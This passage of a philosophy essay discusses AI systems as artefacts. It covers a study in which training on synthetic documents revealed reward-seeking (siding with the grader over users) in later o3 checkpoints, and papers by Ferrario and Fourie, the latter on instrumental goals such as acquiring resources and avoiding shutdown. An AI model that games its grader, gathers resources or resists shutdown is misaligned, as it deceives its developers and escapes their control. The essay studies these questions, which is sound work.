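Reward-seeking is such a case. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The designers want the model to do the tasks properly, but it may learn to aim for a high score instead. This is hard to detect because, as Højmark and colleagues explain, a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

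Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believes about the grader by training it further on synthetic documents. Changing that belief alone would not be enough. If the documents lead a model to believe that the grader prefers one style of code, and the model starts to write in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. They therefore gave the model conflicting beliefs, in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, and measured how often it followed each preference.

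They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. The beliefs were artificial, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use. But the comparison between stages is good evidence that training strengthened a tendency the designers had not asked for.

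On a selection theory, the model's function is plausibly to please the grader, since training rewarded that, but the designers intended something else. This mismatch is very nearly the break that Jayanti describes, and it happens before the model has any customers. An intentionalist can still call the model defective, though it would be odd to call it broken when it does so well by the standard used to train it.

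### Two later accounts of AI systems as artefacts

Two papers from 2025 also treat AI systems as artefacts. Neither cites Jayanti's chapter, but both have consequences for his argument.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks when two AI systems are the same system, and when one system survives a change. These questions arise because designers keep retraining their models, which Ferrario regards as a form of redesign. Each system has a "techno-function", the technical capability its designers intend, such as predicting credit risk. It also has a set of commitments, such as staying above 90 per cent accuracy or keeping false alarms below a limit.

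Ferrario then assigns each system a level of trustworthiness that can change over time. In a toy example where only accuracy matters, the level is 1 at 90 per cent accuracy or more, 0.5 from 70 up to 90 per cent, and 0 below that. Two systems are the same at a given time if they have the same techno-function, the same commitments and the same level. Two parcel-sorting machines with different internal models can therefore count as the same system. But if two hospitals buy copies of one program for finding fractures and only one maintains its copy well, the copies stop being the same system.

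On this account, the techno-function comes from the designers, so misalignment cannot be a change of function and would have to appear as a broken commitment. But a reward-seeking model may keep every commitment that anyone has thought to test, and Ferrario's criteria would then treat it as identical to a model that pursues what its designers want. Adding a commitment to pursue the intended goal would help only if somebody could measure whether a model keeps it, which Højmark and colleagues are trying to do.

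Fourie's *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025) is closer to Jayanti on this point. Instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, help a system achieve its other goals. For Aristotle, a natural thing such as an oak has its ends within itself, whereas an artefact's ends come from its makers and users. Once someone sets an end, certain means become necessary to it. A house requires beams, and a bed has to be stable and roughly level. Fourie argues that, similarly, an AI system with a long-term objective and scarce resources may need to acquire more of them, even if no designer mentioned it.

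Fourie regards unwanted instrumental goals as features of complex artefacts, not malfunctions. Developers cannot remove them all as they would bugs, so they should manage them, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans. Some of these goals may also arise by accident, when a system meets conditions that nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of an accident is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

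Fourie agrees with Jayanti that a system can depart from its designers' intentions without being broken. But Fourie explains the departure by a kind of necessity that also applies to beds and houses, which makes AI a complicated case of something ordinary. The comparison with the bed is not entirely convincing, because the carpenter has to provide the level frame a bed needs, while an AI system that needs more computing power may acquire it itself.
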